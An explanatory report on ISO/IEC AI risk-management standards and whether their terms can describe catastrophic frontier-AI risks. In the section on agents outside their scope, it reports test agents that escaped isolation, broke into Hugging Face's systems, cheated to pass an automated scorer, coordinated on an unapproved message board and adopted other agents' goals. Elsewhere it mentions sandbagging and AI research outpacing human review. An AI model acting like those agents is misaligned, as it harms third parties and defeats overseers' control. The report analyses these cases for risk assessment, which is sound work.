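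*System hardware* includes the chips, memory and sensors that a model needs, and a fault in any of them can corrupt its results. For example, a damaged memory cell could change a stored value in a model that inspects brake parts, causing it to pass a cracked part. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* points out that AI models move more data and do more arithmetic than ordinary software, so a fault has more chances to cause a failure. According to some reports, redundancy inside the models suppresses some of these errors, but it is difficult to predict how many.

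*System life cycle* issues are mistakes in how people plan, build, test, run or retire a system. Careless reuse is one example. A model that recognises people in holiday photos may not recognise workers in helmets and protective clothing, so a company that reused it in a factory's warning system would put those workers in danger. The stage at which a problem arises also affects who can deal with it. Schnitzer and colleagues explain that biased data comes from the collection and preparation stages, while drift appears only in operation. Poor design choices are hard to measure, so they suggest requiring developers to write down the reasons for their choices.

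*Technology readiness* is how mature a technology is for its intended use. A clinic that adopts a newly released speech recogniser for its medical notes may be the first to discover that the software confuses two drug names. Evidence of maturity includes hours of operation in a similar setting and the incidents users reported in that time. Mature technology can also be dangerous, because people may stop paying attention to its risks.

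These headings overlap. If a delivery robot drives into a pond after its first snowfall, one team might blame the complex environment, another the lack of snow in the training data, and a third the testing, and all three could be right. Annex B therefore works better as a checklist than as a classification, and comparing two companies by how many risks they report under each heading would be a mistake.

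The headings are also very general. Schnitzer and colleagues found SC 42's guidance on AI risk too abstract to apply easily, so they drew up a more detailed list. Its first entry is an inadequate description of the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. A developer can check for a missing description more easily than for "complexity of environment". They classify each entry by life cycle stage, by the kind of method it calls for, and by whether it concerns the AI software or the whole application.

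### How the 2022 taxonomy differs

*Sources of Risk of AI Systems* has eight headings. Five correspond to Annex B: automation, complexity, transparency, hardware and maturity. The other three are fairness, privacy and security, which ISO/IEC treat as objectives. The article has no separate headings for machine learning or the life cycle, and discusses drift and data quality mainly under complexity.

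The ISO/IEC arrangement is clearer in that it separates sources of risk from the objectives at stake. Fairness is an objective rather than a cause, and the German researchers themselves trace unfair results to causes such as unbalanced data. Security is a less obvious case. The researchers describe experiments in which stickers on traffic signs made a model misread the signs. Their taxonomy treats security as the source of risk, whereas in ISO terms the source would be the model's sensitivity to small changes in its input, the misreading would be an event, and security and safety would be the objectives at stake.

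The researchers were concerned with accidents at work, so they used the Guide 51 definition of risk, which covers only harm. They also compared their list with work in progress at SC 42's Working Group 3, so the similarity between their list and Annex B is not independent evidence that either is complete. Their comparison with fatal accidents is better evidence. They checked whether an assessment based on their list would have covered the technical faults behind each accident, found that it would have missed weaknesses in hardware, and added a heading for them. But this check can only find sources of risk that have already caused an accident.

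### The eleven objectives

ANSI also lists the eleven objectives in Annex A. The table's right-hand column applies them to a hypothetical model that ranks CVs for an employer.

| Objective | What it could mean for the hiring model |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Someone at the company answers for wrong rejections |
| AI expertise | Recruiters know what the model can and cannot judge |
| Availability and quality of training and test data | The company has enough accurate CVs from every group of applicants |
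| Environmental impact | The model does not waste energy |
| Fairness | Equally good applicants have equal chances |
| Maintainability | Engineers can update the model when the jobs change |
| Privacy | Applicants' details stay confidential |
| Robustness | An unusual layout does not lower an applicant's rank |
| Safety | The model does not recommend untrained people for dangerous work |
| Security | Applicants cannot raise their rank with hidden text |
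| Transparency and explainability | Applicants can find out why the company rejected them |

The list mixes things people want for their own sake, such as fairness, privacy and safety, with things a company wants mostly as a means to something else, such as AI expertise and good data. Annex A lists transparency and explainability as an objective, and Annex B lists a lack of them as a risk source.

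A company also has to decide what it means by each objective. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* describes nine measures of fairness, and they can conflict. Suppose 100 people from the north of a country and 100 from the south apply for jobs, and 50 of the northerners and 30 of the southerners are qualified. The model shortlists 80% of the qualified applicants from each region and nobody else, which makes 40 northerners and 24 southerners. This is fair under *equality of opportunity*, because qualified people from both regions have the same chance of being shortlisted. It is unfair under *statistical parity*, because 40% of all northern applicants are shortlisted and only 24% of southern ones. A report of a "risk to fairness" is vague until the company says which measure it uses.

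### From a source to a risk statement

In his slides, Deussen described AI risks as "related to" objectives and "caused by" sources. This suggests a simple pattern for a risk statement: because of a source, an event could happen, with a consequence for an objective. For the hiring model, a team might write:

- Because the training data contain few CVs from women (machine learning), the model could rank qualified women too low, and the company would treat them unfairly (fairness).
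- Because recruiters follow the ranking without reading the CVs (level of automation), a good applicant could lose an interview without anyone having made the decision (accountability).
- Because the software that reads the CVs is new (technology readiness), it could misread unusual layouts, and the ranking would depend on design instead of merit (robustness).

A team that checks every source against every objective has 7 × 11 = 77 pairs to consider. Many will be irrelevant, but some may reveal a risk nobody had thought of, such as the effect of a discarded hard disk on applicants' privacy.

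The team needs to estimate likelihood and severity in the risk analysis, because a risk statement does not show how large the risk is. Suppose 2,000 qualified women apply in a year, and the model rejects 15% of them but only 10% of qualified men. It then rejects 300 of these women, 100 more than it would at the men's rate. The company can compare those 100 extra rejections with its risk criteria.

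According to Deussen, ISO/IEC 23894 covers risks to the organisation and treats effects on individuals, society and the environment as part of these. A draft European standard, *AI Risk Management*, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and is explicitly not for managing risks that organisations face. A company following the draft would have to consider the harm to the women even if none of them sued.

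### Related lists and a possible revision

Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar list of objectives and risk sources. *ISO IEC DTR 5469*, a draft report on functional safety, also has headings on automation, transparency and the environment.

There is no sign yet of a revision of ISO/IEC 23894. In May 2026, a Serbian catalogue entry for the ISO/IEC text still listed the 2023 edition as published and mentioned no successor, though early plans for one may exist.

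China's national standards body has proposed a separate document instead. The proposal, ISO's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), lists an Alibaba employee as project leader and a target publication date of January 2027. It argues that 23894 contains no objectives or risk sources for generative AI, and that it omits problems such as hallucination, attacks through prompts, and easier access to dangerous knowledge. This is a little too strong, since broad headings such as machine learning also apply to generative models, but Annex B has no headings for these specific problems. The new document would use the risk management process in 23894, so developers of generative AI would need both.

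## What do the controls of ISO/IEC 42001 require?

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess the risks and impacts of its AI systems, choose controls, and explain its choices in a statement of applicability. The organisation compares its chosen controls with the 38 in Annex A, most of which require a process, a record or a person in charge. It can leave out any of these if it justifies the omission. The standard does not list harms that every developer must analyse or limit how dangerous a model may be, so two developers can both conform and still treat the same threat very differently.

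### From scope to audit

The organisation first sets the scope of its management system. ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to determine its role (whether it develops, provides or uses AI systems), the internal and external issues relevant to its purpose, and the parties with an interest in its work. The organisation then chooses the scope itself and documents it. The scope can cover only part of a company, in which case "top management" means the people who run that part. A developer could probably include the chatbot it sells and exclude the team that trains its next model.

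Within that scope, the organisation assesses risks in much the same steps as in ISO 31000 and covers the consequences for itself, individuals and societies. Its repeated assessments must give results that are comparable over time, but they need not be comparable with another organisation's.

The organisation must also carry out an impact assessment and take its results into account in the risk assessment. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, explains that the impact assessment is about outside groups and society, while the risk assessment is about the organisation and its objectives. In its example, StackAware, a company that uses OpenAI's speech recognition, listed wider concerns that included political bias, copyright infringement and model collapse (the decline of models trained on other models' output). StackAware had to find these concerns itself because the standard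 doesn't supply them.

The organisation then decides how to treat each risk and which controls it needs. It compares its choices with Annex A only afterwards, to check that it hasn't overlooked any necessary controls. *ISO 42001 Controls*, a guide from the compliance company Konfirmity, warns that teams often miss this point and that Annex A is a catalogue, not a checklist to implement from top to bottom.

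The statement of applicability lists the necessary controls, gives reasons for including or excluding controls, and must reflect every risk the organisation has identified. An organisation can add its own controls. Management approves the treatment plan and accepts the remaining risk. The organisation then runs the management system, audits it internally and corrects any failures to meet the requirements. If the organisation wants a certificate, an outside auditor also checks the system.

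### The nine groups of controls

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), which compares ISO/IEC 42001 with American and European rules, counts 38 controls under nine objectives. Annex A lists the controls in four pages, and Annex B gives 25 pages of guidance on implementing them. Both annexes are normative, but an organisation's statement of applicability does not have to justify departures from the guidance in Annex B.

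| Group | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy | 3 | Write a policy on developing or using AI systems |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Give people a way to report concerns about the organisation's AI work |
| Resources | 5 | Record the computing resources a system uses |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess a system's effects on society |
| AI system life cycle | 9 | Set measures and criteria for testing a system |
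| Data | 5 | Record where the data came from |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Keep use in line with the system's intended use |
| Third parties and customers | 3 | Check that suppliers' work fits the organisation's approach to responsible AI |

A frontier developer probably does most of these things already, at least informally. The controls mainly require it to decide who does them and to keep evidence that they are done.

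### The controls closest to threat modelling

The four controls on impact assessment require organisations to have an assessment process, keep records for a set period, assess effects on individuals and groups, and assess effects on societies. Annex B's guidance on societal effects covers the environment, the economy, government, health and safety, and culture. It mentions deepfakes and election interference, and advises organisations to consider how people could misuse a system to harm society. A biological attack would fit under health and safety, but the guidance does not list it as an example.

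The control on verification and validation requires measures for testing a system and criteria for using them. A developer could meet it with *red teaming*, in which experts try to make a model behave dangerously, and a rule that nobody may release the model until it passes. The developer could also meet it with tests of accuracy and speed. The control doesn't specify which properties to test, so its value for a threat model depends on what the developer was already worried about.

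The monitoring control covers an AI system in operation, including its performance, repairs and updates. The guidance lists data poisoning (corrupting the training data) and model theft, both attacks on the system itself, as threats to watch for. A developer that also wants to catch people using the system to carry out an attack, such as someone spreading questions about a virus over twenty accounts, has to add that purpose to its monitoring. The event logs covered by another control could provide the data.

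The organisation needs a plan to inform the system's users about incidents. This works well for a data leak, where the users are the victims. If a criminal used a chatbot to help poison a water supply, the victims might never have used it, and doctors and the police would most need to know. A developer can extend its plan to them, and the law may require it to, but a plan that only covers users would meet the wording of the control. A separate control lets outsiders report harmful effects to the organisation.

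The control on intended use requires the organisation to use AI systems in line with their intended uses and documentation. It belongs to the group of controls for organisations that use AI, so it would apply more naturally to a bank that uses a credit-scoring model than to the model's supplier. A supplier that wants to restrict how its customers use the model would rely on the controls for customers and for user information.

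### What ISO/IEC 42005 adds

In May 2025, ISO/IEC published a separate guide to impact assessment, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*. It covers when to carry out an assessment, who is responsible, what to record and how to deal with the harms and benefits found. Its annexes include a template and a two-page taxonomy of harms and benefits, which is the nearest thing to a list of harms in this group of standards. The taxonomy and the annex on using the guide with 42001 are both informative, meaning that they set no requirements.

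The guide also helps with misuse, for which ISO/IEC 22989 has no entry. In the final draft, ISO/IEC (2025) define five kinds of use:

| Term | Meaning in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Use for which a system is designed |
| Unintended use | Use for which it is not designed |
| Restricted use | Use that laws, company policies or contracts constrain |
| Sensitive use | Use that can do significant harm to individuals, groups or societies |
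| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Use the developer or provider did not intend, but which can result from the readily predictable behaviour of intended users |

One request can fall into several of these categories. If a company's terms forbid weapons research, a request for help with a nerve agent is an unintended, restricted and sensitive use. Whether it is also a reasonably foreseeable misuse is less clear, because that definition refers to *intended users*. A developer could argue that it never designed its chatbot for terrorists. An opponent could reply that the developer designed it for the general public, and that some members of the public are terrorists.

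The definition comes from Guide 51, the product safety guide, and a note adds that predictable behaviour includes the behaviour of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. It suits accidents, such as a child swallowing a toy, better than deliberate attacks on a model. "Restricted use" and "sensitive use" are safer terms for a threat model because neither depends on who the user is.

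The guide allows an organisation to limit full assessments to systems it considers "high-risk", provided it documents what that means. The organisation can use a shorter assessment to identify these systems. It should reassess a system before making certain changes, for example to its intended use, data or performance. A new version that is much better at chemistry would therefore be a reason to reassess. The change itself triggers the reassessment, whereas a capability threshold would trigger it at a particular level of ability. The guide also has a clause on thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses and on scales for impacts, but each organisation sets its own.

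ISO/IEC 42001 and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 define an impact assessment slightly differently. Under 42001, an organisation identifies, evaluates and *addresses* impacts, while under the draft of 42005 it only *considers* them. A company that finds a serious danger and does nothing about it has arguably met the weaker definition. The 42001 definition applies to certification.

### A statement of applicability for a frontier developer

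Suppose a developer sells access to a large language model and sets the scope of its management system to cover testing, releasing and supporting that model. Its risk assessment finds that the model might help someone grow a dangerous virus, and that thieves might steal the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. Part of its statement of applicability might look like this:

| Control | Decision | Justification | Evidence |
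|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing societal impacts | Include | Advice on viruses could contribute to an epidemic | Impact assessment, updated before each release |
| Verification and validation | Include | The company needs to know how much the model helps a novice | Test plan, results and release criteria |
| Intended use | Exclude | No team within the scope uses an AI system in its own work | Scope document and staff rules |
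| Two people must approve any copy of the weights | Add | A thief could run the model without its filters, and Annex A has no specific control against this | Log of approvals |

An auditor could question any of these rows. For example, if the support team used the model to draft its emails, the reason for excluding the control on intended use would be false. The auditor could also ask for the approval log and compare it with the actual copies of the weights.

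These rows contain a danger, a safeguard, a reason and a record, which is much of what a reader would want from a safety framework. But they don't show how likely an epidemic is, how much help for a novice would be too much, or whether the filters work. Those answers would be in the risk assessment and test results, if the developer has produced good ones. The standard doesn't require a company to publish its statement, so outsiders may never see the rows.

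### Could a developer leave out biological misuse?

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, sell similar chatbots. Alder works with biologists on a detailed threat model of a novice who tries to grow a virus. Birch's assessment covers service outages, leaks of personal data and biased answers, but not biology. Each company treats the risks it found and includes all of them in its statement of applicability. Since the requirement covers only identified risks, Birch's statement can be complete without mentioning viruses.

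The clauses on context do little to prevent this. Birch must determine which external issues are relevant to its purpose and affect the results of its management system. Climate change is the only issue named as one whose relevance every organisation must decide on, and the clause does not require Birch to ask the same question about pandemics. The public is an interested party, because the term includes anyone a decision can affect, but Birch determines which interested parties are relevant and which of their requirements its management system will address.

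The clause on impact assessment supports a much stronger argument against Birch. It requires an organisation to determine how a system's deployment, intended use and *foreseeable misuse* could affect individuals and societies. Birch can't avoid this by excluding the Annex A control on societal impacts, because the clause is one of the standard's main requirements, which are mandatory. Birch would also struggle to call biological misuse unforeseeable when its competitors publish threat models about it. If an auditor asked about biological misuse and found that Birch had never considered it, the auditor would have good grounds to record a failure to conform.

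So if the auditor does the job well, Birch probably has to write something, though it could be very short. Half a page arguing that textbooks already contain the dangerous information would be a documented assessment of a foreseeable misuse. Birch might also rely on the narrow definition in 42005 and argue that attackers are not its intended users, but an auditor doesn't have to accept that, because 42005 is only guidance.

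Even if both companies did the same careful study, they could act on it differently. Suppose each asks 20 novices to complete a harmless laboratory exercise that resembles work with a dangerous virus, and 6 of them (30%) succeed with the model's help. Alder's criteria allow a success rate of at most 5%, so it has to add safeguards or hold the model back. Birch's criteria allow up to 50%, so it can release the model. Both have compared the result with their criteria, as the standard requires. The standard sets no capability threshold, so an auditor could not use it to judge 50% too high.

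### What the standard adds to the vocabulary

ISO/IEC 42001 mostly adds names for roles, duties and records. It uses six groups of roles from ISO/IEC 22989: AI providers, producers, customers, partners, subjects and relevant authorities. Threat models could use these roles to show who is responsible for a safeguard. If a hospital buys a chatbot from a company that built it on another developer's model, "the developer" could mean either company, while "the AI producer that trained the model" and "the AI provider that sells the chatbot" are clear. "Statement of applicability" would also be a useful name for a public list of safeguards with reasons, which frontier safety frameworks don't always provide.

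The standard also settles one of the ambiguities in 22989 by defining "control" in the risk-management sense from ISO 31000. According to a note, controls may not always have the intended effect, so a company that lists a filter as a control has not shown that the filter works.

The entry for "risk" in ISO/IEC 42001 is less helpful. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", without the words "on objectives" that 22989 takes from ISO 31000. The wording is part of a structure that ISO's management system standards share. Its advantage is that deaths among the public count even if they aren't covered by the company's objectives, but the definition alone doesn't specify whose losses to count. "Performance" can also be unclear, because it can refer to either an AI system or the management system. A company that reports it has "evaluated performance under ISO/IEC 42001" may have reviewed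 its audit schedule without testing a model.

Tables that match one framework to another don't remove such differences. NIST, the US standards institute, has published a table pairing its own voluntary AI risk framework with a final draft of 42001. It matches a provision about an organisation's "risk tolerance" with the clauses on risk assessment and treatment. This helps a company find the right clause, but it doesn't establish that "risk tolerance" and "risk criteria" mean the same thing.

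Dhiman argues that many of these tables are misleading because the frameworks differ in more than wording. The EU AI Act is binding law and regulates AI systems according to their intended purpose. NIST's framework is voluntary and treats risk as something to measure in context. ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation. In Dhiman's example, a bank's credit-scoring model is high-risk under the Act because the Act lists that use, even if the risk appears modest when the bank measures it. Under 42001, the meaning of "high risk" has to come from the context, a contract or the law. Dhiman therefore recommends recording each framework's verdict separately. This is sensible advice for anyone who writes "high-risk" in a safety report, although Dhiman has not tested the larger scheme it belongs to in a real organisation.

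### What a certificate establishes

A certificate shows that an independent body has audited an organisation's management system and found that it conforms to 42001 within the stated scope. According to Dhiman, it typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. Certification has some value because a company that promises to test its models but keeps no record of any tests should have trouble getting certified, and outsiders otherwise have few ways to check such promises.

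A 42001 certificate does not prove that a model is safe, that the company looked for the right dangers, or that its risk criteria are strict enough. It also does not prove that a system complies with the law, and Dhiman calls treating it as such proof a category error. In March 2026 the European standards body CEN approved the text of 42001 unchanged as a European standard, but that approval alone does not change what a certificate proves. Product certification is separate and has its own standards, though a product certifier can use a 42001 certificate to avoid repeating some of the work.

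The value of a certificate also depends on the certifier. In July 2025, 19 months after 42001, ISO and IEC published rules for certifiers in ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025). These add to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. BSI (2025) says in its catalogue that this certification market is new and that its auditors need specific competence.

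Much of 42006 concerns independence. The final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) forbids certifiers to advise their 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management, or to carry out those clients' internal audits, even under another name. Certifiers can teach public courses and point out where a client could improve, as long as they don't recommend a specific solution. They also need insurance or a similar arrangement, with cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. It covers damage from failures to comply with 42001, not product liability.

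The rules on competence matter more for catastrophic risks. Auditors need to know about AI, the relevant law and the client's business, and the certifier must define what else the audit team needs to know for the technical areas in scope. Team members can combine their skills to meet these requirements. The draft's examples of technical areas include language processing, image recognition, fraud detection and healthcare. A certifier could decide that auditing a chatbot developer also requires someone who understands biological weapons, but the draft does not name that field. Without such a person, the auditors might be unable to judge the argument in Birch's half page on viruses.

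## Can these terms describe catastrophic risks from frontier AI?

The general risk terms in the ISO/IEC standards can describe catastrophic risks from frontier AI, but the standards' lists of AI risk sources do little to help an assessor find those risks. "Source", "event", "consequence" and "control" all apply to the three cases below: a biological attack aided by a model, AI agents that exceed their authority, and AI research that outpaces oversight. Most of the gaps are in the sources. ISO/IEC 23894 has no heading for a dangerous capability, a model's propensity to misbehave or a malicious user, and at least one of these is central to each case.

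### Three risks in four words

ISO defines the four words in ISO 31073 (2022), the successor to Guide 73. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the standard as freely available, so anyone can check the definitions behind this table.

| Case | Source | Event | Consequence | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novice makes a biological weapon | A model that can guide laboratory work, open to anyone, and a user who wants to kill | The novice releases a virus | Deaths, perhaps in the millions | Filters, vetting of customers, monitoring of accounts |
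| Agents act outside their authorised scope | Agents with hacking skills that won't give up on impossible tasks, and weak isolation | The agents break into another company's systems | Stolen data and halted research, or worse if the target is a hospital | Isolation, monitoring, rules for stopping a run |
| AI research outpaces oversight | AI systems that change training code faster than people can check it | A dangerous flaw enters the next model unnoticed | Many people rely on a model with weakened safeguards | Limits on pace, human approval, independent checks |

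The word "consequence" covers outcomes of any size, from three deaths to three million, so a writer who means a catastrophe has to say how large a consequence must be to count as one.

### A novice with a biological weapon

The term "risk source" suits a model that could help someone grow a pathogen, because the ISO definition covers elements that give rise to risk in combination. The model and a user who wants to kill might each do no harm without the other. Ziosi and colleagues give pathogens as an example of a hazard, and the model's ability to help grow one is arguably a hazard too.

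None of the seven headings in Annex B of 23894 describes this source well. They mostly concern ways a system can fail, or ways people can fail to understand or supervise it. Here the model works properly and gives correct answers, but to an attacker. "Machine learning" is the nearest heading, since the model learned its biology from data, but an assessor using it will look for errors and gaps in the data, when the risk here arises because the data were accurate and thorough. "Technology readiness" is misleading, because an immature model that confuses two laboratory procedures would be less useful to an attacker than a mature one.

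The list of objectives is more helpful because "safety" covers the deaths, even if whoever compiled the risk register was thinking of accidents. But there is no standard term for the dangerous capability or for the malicious user. "Restricted use" and "sensitive use" from ISO/IEC 42005 describe what the novice asks for, not who is asking or how much the model can help.

The writer also has to choose whether the event is the model's answer, the successful growth of the virus or its release. The developer can usually observe only the answer. Suppose two developers have identical models. One counts harmful answers and reports 200 events in a year, while the other counts attacks and reports none. Both have used "event" correctly, so the writer needs to state which step the term refers to.

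### Agents outside their authorised scope

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, running them as agents that it had meant to keep isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity. The agents obtained some private data and credentials, and no person had directed them to attack anyone.

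METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were still trying to get a passing score. METR concludes that they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions.

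METR's inquiry had limits. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July, did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report, and relied heavily on AI tools to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says it noted any redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

The event here is the break-in, and the consequences include the lost data and several weeks of disrupted research. The incident was not a catastrophe, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, but the company calls it a "warning shot". The terms "event" and "consequence" would also describe an intrusion that shut down a hospital.

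The risk sources are harder to name in standard terms. OpenAI identifies four patterns in the agents' behaviour: cheating to earn a higher score, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents. All four are propensities, and Annex B has no heading for propensities.

Filing them under "level of automation" would stretch the term. Two agents can both work overnight without supervision, at the same level of automation, while one stays within its test and the other breaks into a company. The level of automation helps explain why nobody stopped the agents sooner, but not why they attacked. "Autonomy" in the ISO/IEC 22989 sense fits better, since it means a system's ability to change its own goal or domain of use without outside control. The agents certainly left their intended domain, and OpenAI found that some had stopped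 working on their own tasks to help the group.

The term "system life cycle" applies directly to part of the incident, because mistakes in planning a test fall within the life cycle. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it uses in its products, and its monitoring of the models' reasoning did not cover these evaluations.

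The vocabulary has no term for a group of agents either. ISO/IEC 22989 defines a single agent that responds to its environment, so the other 1,199 agents would have to count as part of that environment. The term "complexity of environment" could then cover them, but not how they divided up work and influenced one another.

A developer that adds "propensity" to its vocabulary still needs to use it carefully. About 58% of the agents on the message board joined the attack. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and if the total was 20,000, for example, only 3.5% of them joined. Both percentages describe a propensity to attack, but under different conditions.

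"Control" in the risk-management sense is easy to apply here. In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) groups its response under research security, monitoring of the models' reasoning, alignment training and incident response. These measures are all controls because they modify the risk. Better isolation makes a break-in less likely, faster incident response limits the consequences, and alignment training is meant to change the source of the risk.

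### Research faster than oversight

The third case is hypothetical. A developer's AI agents propose changes to the code that trains its next model, and its reviewers can check 50 changes a day. The agents propose 40 a day at first, and their output doubles every two months. After six months they propose 320 a day, and the reviewers can check fewer than one in six. One unchecked change weakens the training that makes the next model refuse dangerous requests, and the developer releases that model.

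"Level of automation" fits this case well, since it covers people who notice a problem too late or can't step in. "System life cycle" fits too. "Event" can also apply, even though there is no single day on which oversight breaks down, because the ISO definition includes a change of circumstances. The team could define an earlier event as the day when proposals first exceed what the reviewers can check. In this example that happens after about 20 days, and the company could set an alarm for it.

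The vocabulary has no term for the speed of the change. An assessor can record how automated a system is today, but the danger comes from research moving faster than the checking. ISO/IEC's *Guidance on risk management* (2023) does say, in a table of principles, that risk management should be dynamic, and it notes that some AI systems adapt on their own. That remark fits a product that keeps learning from its users, but it would have to be read broadly to cover a company whose models help build their successors.

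The July incident shows on a small scale how oversight can fall behind. METR had little time to examine over a thousand very long transcripts, so it delegated much of the work to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. An internal team at OpenAI had seen message board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its importance.

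| | Biological weapon | Agents outside their scope | Research faster than oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms that fit | Source, event, consequence, control, safety | Source, event, consequence, control, autonomy, system life cycle | Source, event, consequence, control, level of automation, system life cycle |
| Terms that fit only when stretched | Machine learning | Level of automation, complexity of environment | The principle that risk management is dynamic |
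| Missing terms | Dangerous capability, malicious user | Dangerous capability, propensity, group of agents | Dangerous capability, difference between the speed of research and of checking |

### The argument that the vocabulary reaches these risks

The general terms can describe catastrophic risks because they aren't limited to particular harms. A risk source can be a frayed cable, a corrupt manager or a model that understands virology. ISO/IEC 23894 also states that AI can introduce new or emergent risks, and it advises organisations to set up ways to identify emerging "risks, trends, technologies, uses and actors". An attacker with a chatbot counts as an emerging actor, and biological misuse as an emerging use. Organisations can add to Annex B, so they can record risks that have no heading there.

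General terms also last longer than lists of specific risks. If SC 42 had listed catastrophic AI risks in 2022, it would probably have left out an attack on a company by 700 agents trying to understand a test. The word "event" covers that incident without an amendment to the standard.

A long review of frontier AI risk management by Ziosi and colleagues is some evidence for this view. It is organised around the steps in ISO 31000 and 23894, and it uses the ISO definitions of source, event, consequence and control throughout. But Ziosi and colleagues did not find the ISO terms sufficient. They took most of their safety content from Guide 51, which deals only with harm. They also replaced "risk treatment" with "risk mitigation", because treatment includes options that leave the harm unchanged, such as passing the risk to someone else.

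### The argument that it does not

A term as broad as "risk source" gives an assessor little help in identifying particular risks. It covers a can of petrol, but a fire inspector also needs the word "flammable" and a form with a question about flammable liquids. On this view, the test is whether the standards would lead someone to consider a catastrophe they had not already thought of.

The lists suit systems with a known use. ISO/IEC 23894 describes systems that combine technologies "for specific use cases", and Ziosi and colleagues argue that both it and ISO/IEC 42001 primarily address narrow AI. If a system ranks job applicants, an assessor can start from that use and ask what might go wrong. The seven headings work well here and help the assessor identify risks such as unfair rejections, bad data and careless recruiters. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, many of which its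 developer hasn't thought of. An assessor who goes down the same list could fill a risk register with hardware faults, unclear explanations and data drift without ever considering the risk of a pandemic.

A long register can also make people too confident. Ziosi and colleagues report that other researchers recommend lists of risks to reduce blind spots but warn that such lists can seem more complete than they are. The standards allow organisations to add further sources, but this only helps a team that suspects something is missing.

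### What the standards and the developers leave out

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, published in April 2026, covers both the standards and the developers. Its authors work at universities including Oxford, MIT and Stanford, and at several AI policy and safety organisations. They reviewed the literature on each stage of the risk management process and listed the unsolved problems. They classed each problem as a lack of scientific consensus, a mismatch with established risk management, or a failure to put agreed practice into effect, and named who is best placed to work on it.

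Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier AI adds risk sources to those in Annex B. They cite newer regulatory documents that name capabilities, propensities and affordances (what a model's tools, access and deployment allow it to do), and American guidance that adds human behaviour, including misuse. They also find that many developers concentrate on capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or AI research, and on propensities, such as *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming in a test). These developers give less systematic attention to affordances and the context of deployment.

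The standards and the developers' own frameworks therefore have different gaps. An assessor who follows Annex B will consider the environment and the level of automation but may not ask how the model could help a terrorist. Developers' frameworks cover that question, but a developer following one may not consider what changes when a customer connects the model to a bank's payment system.

An evaluation that OpenAI built after the July incident supports the point about context. It measures how often a model compromises the infrastructure around it. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software from the ChatGPT product. A report on "the model's propensity" that didn't mention the set-up could therefore be wrong by a factor of 100. OpenAI ran this test itself and on one kind of task, so the exact figure may not apply elsewhere.

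The review by Ziosi and colleagues is better evidence that these gaps exist than of how large they are. Their claim about developers' priorities cites the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI rather than a count across the industry, and companies revise such documents often. They don't claim to have found every problem and propose no solutions. They also leave out monitoring, communication and record-keeping, which are important when research outpaces oversight. They warn that a stage with few listed problems is not necessarily healthy, since researchers may not have studied it enough. Listed authors do not necessarily endorse every part of the paper.

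### How far both arguments are right

The two arguments are compatible because one is about describing risks and the other is about finding them. Once somebody has thought of the biological attack, the four general terms are enough to describe it in a way that a risk manager from a hospital or an airline would recognise, but the lists would probably not have made anybody think of it.

Even if these terms are broad enough to cover catastrophic risks, developers can use them correctly and still produce reports that a reader can't match. For the same risk, one developer might name the model's capability as the risk source while another names open access to the model. A shared vocabulary also needs common terms for specific risk sources.

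The argument against reach is also too strong, because assessors don't have to rely on the lists alone. Ziosi and colleagues mention that ISO/IEC 23894 recommends looking at incident reports on similar systems. Since August 2026, anyone who follows that advice while assessing an AI agent should come across the attack on Hugging Face. Assessors can also start from a terrible outcome and work back to its possible causes. Risk managers use this technique in other fields, and some researchers recommend it for frontier AI, though it reportedly works poorly for causes that interact in complicated ways, such as competition between companies.

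Incident reports help least with the worst risks because they can't point an assessor to a catastrophe that has never happened. Ziosi and colleagues add that incident databases over-represent cases that attract publicity, rather than those that are most likely or most severe. For a pandemic or a runaway research programme, assessors depend on lists, imagination and other people's threat models, so the gaps in Annex B matter most for these risks.

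### What ISO/IEC TS 8200 adds on controllability

In the cases above, a control is a safeguard. SC 42 covers people's ability to intervene in a running system in a separate document, ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), known as TS 8200. It is a technical specification, approved under different criteria from a full international standard. It keeps the 22989 definition of controllability but defines a controller as an "authorized human or another external agent". The authorization requirement applies at least to humans, so it excludes the thief with a stolen password, whom the 22989 definition includes.

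TS 8200 describes a system by its *states*, the stages or phases of its operation. A state should be observable by qualified people, last long enough for them to test it, and be entered through a defined set of operations. A safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state, including any that is uncertain, is unsafe.

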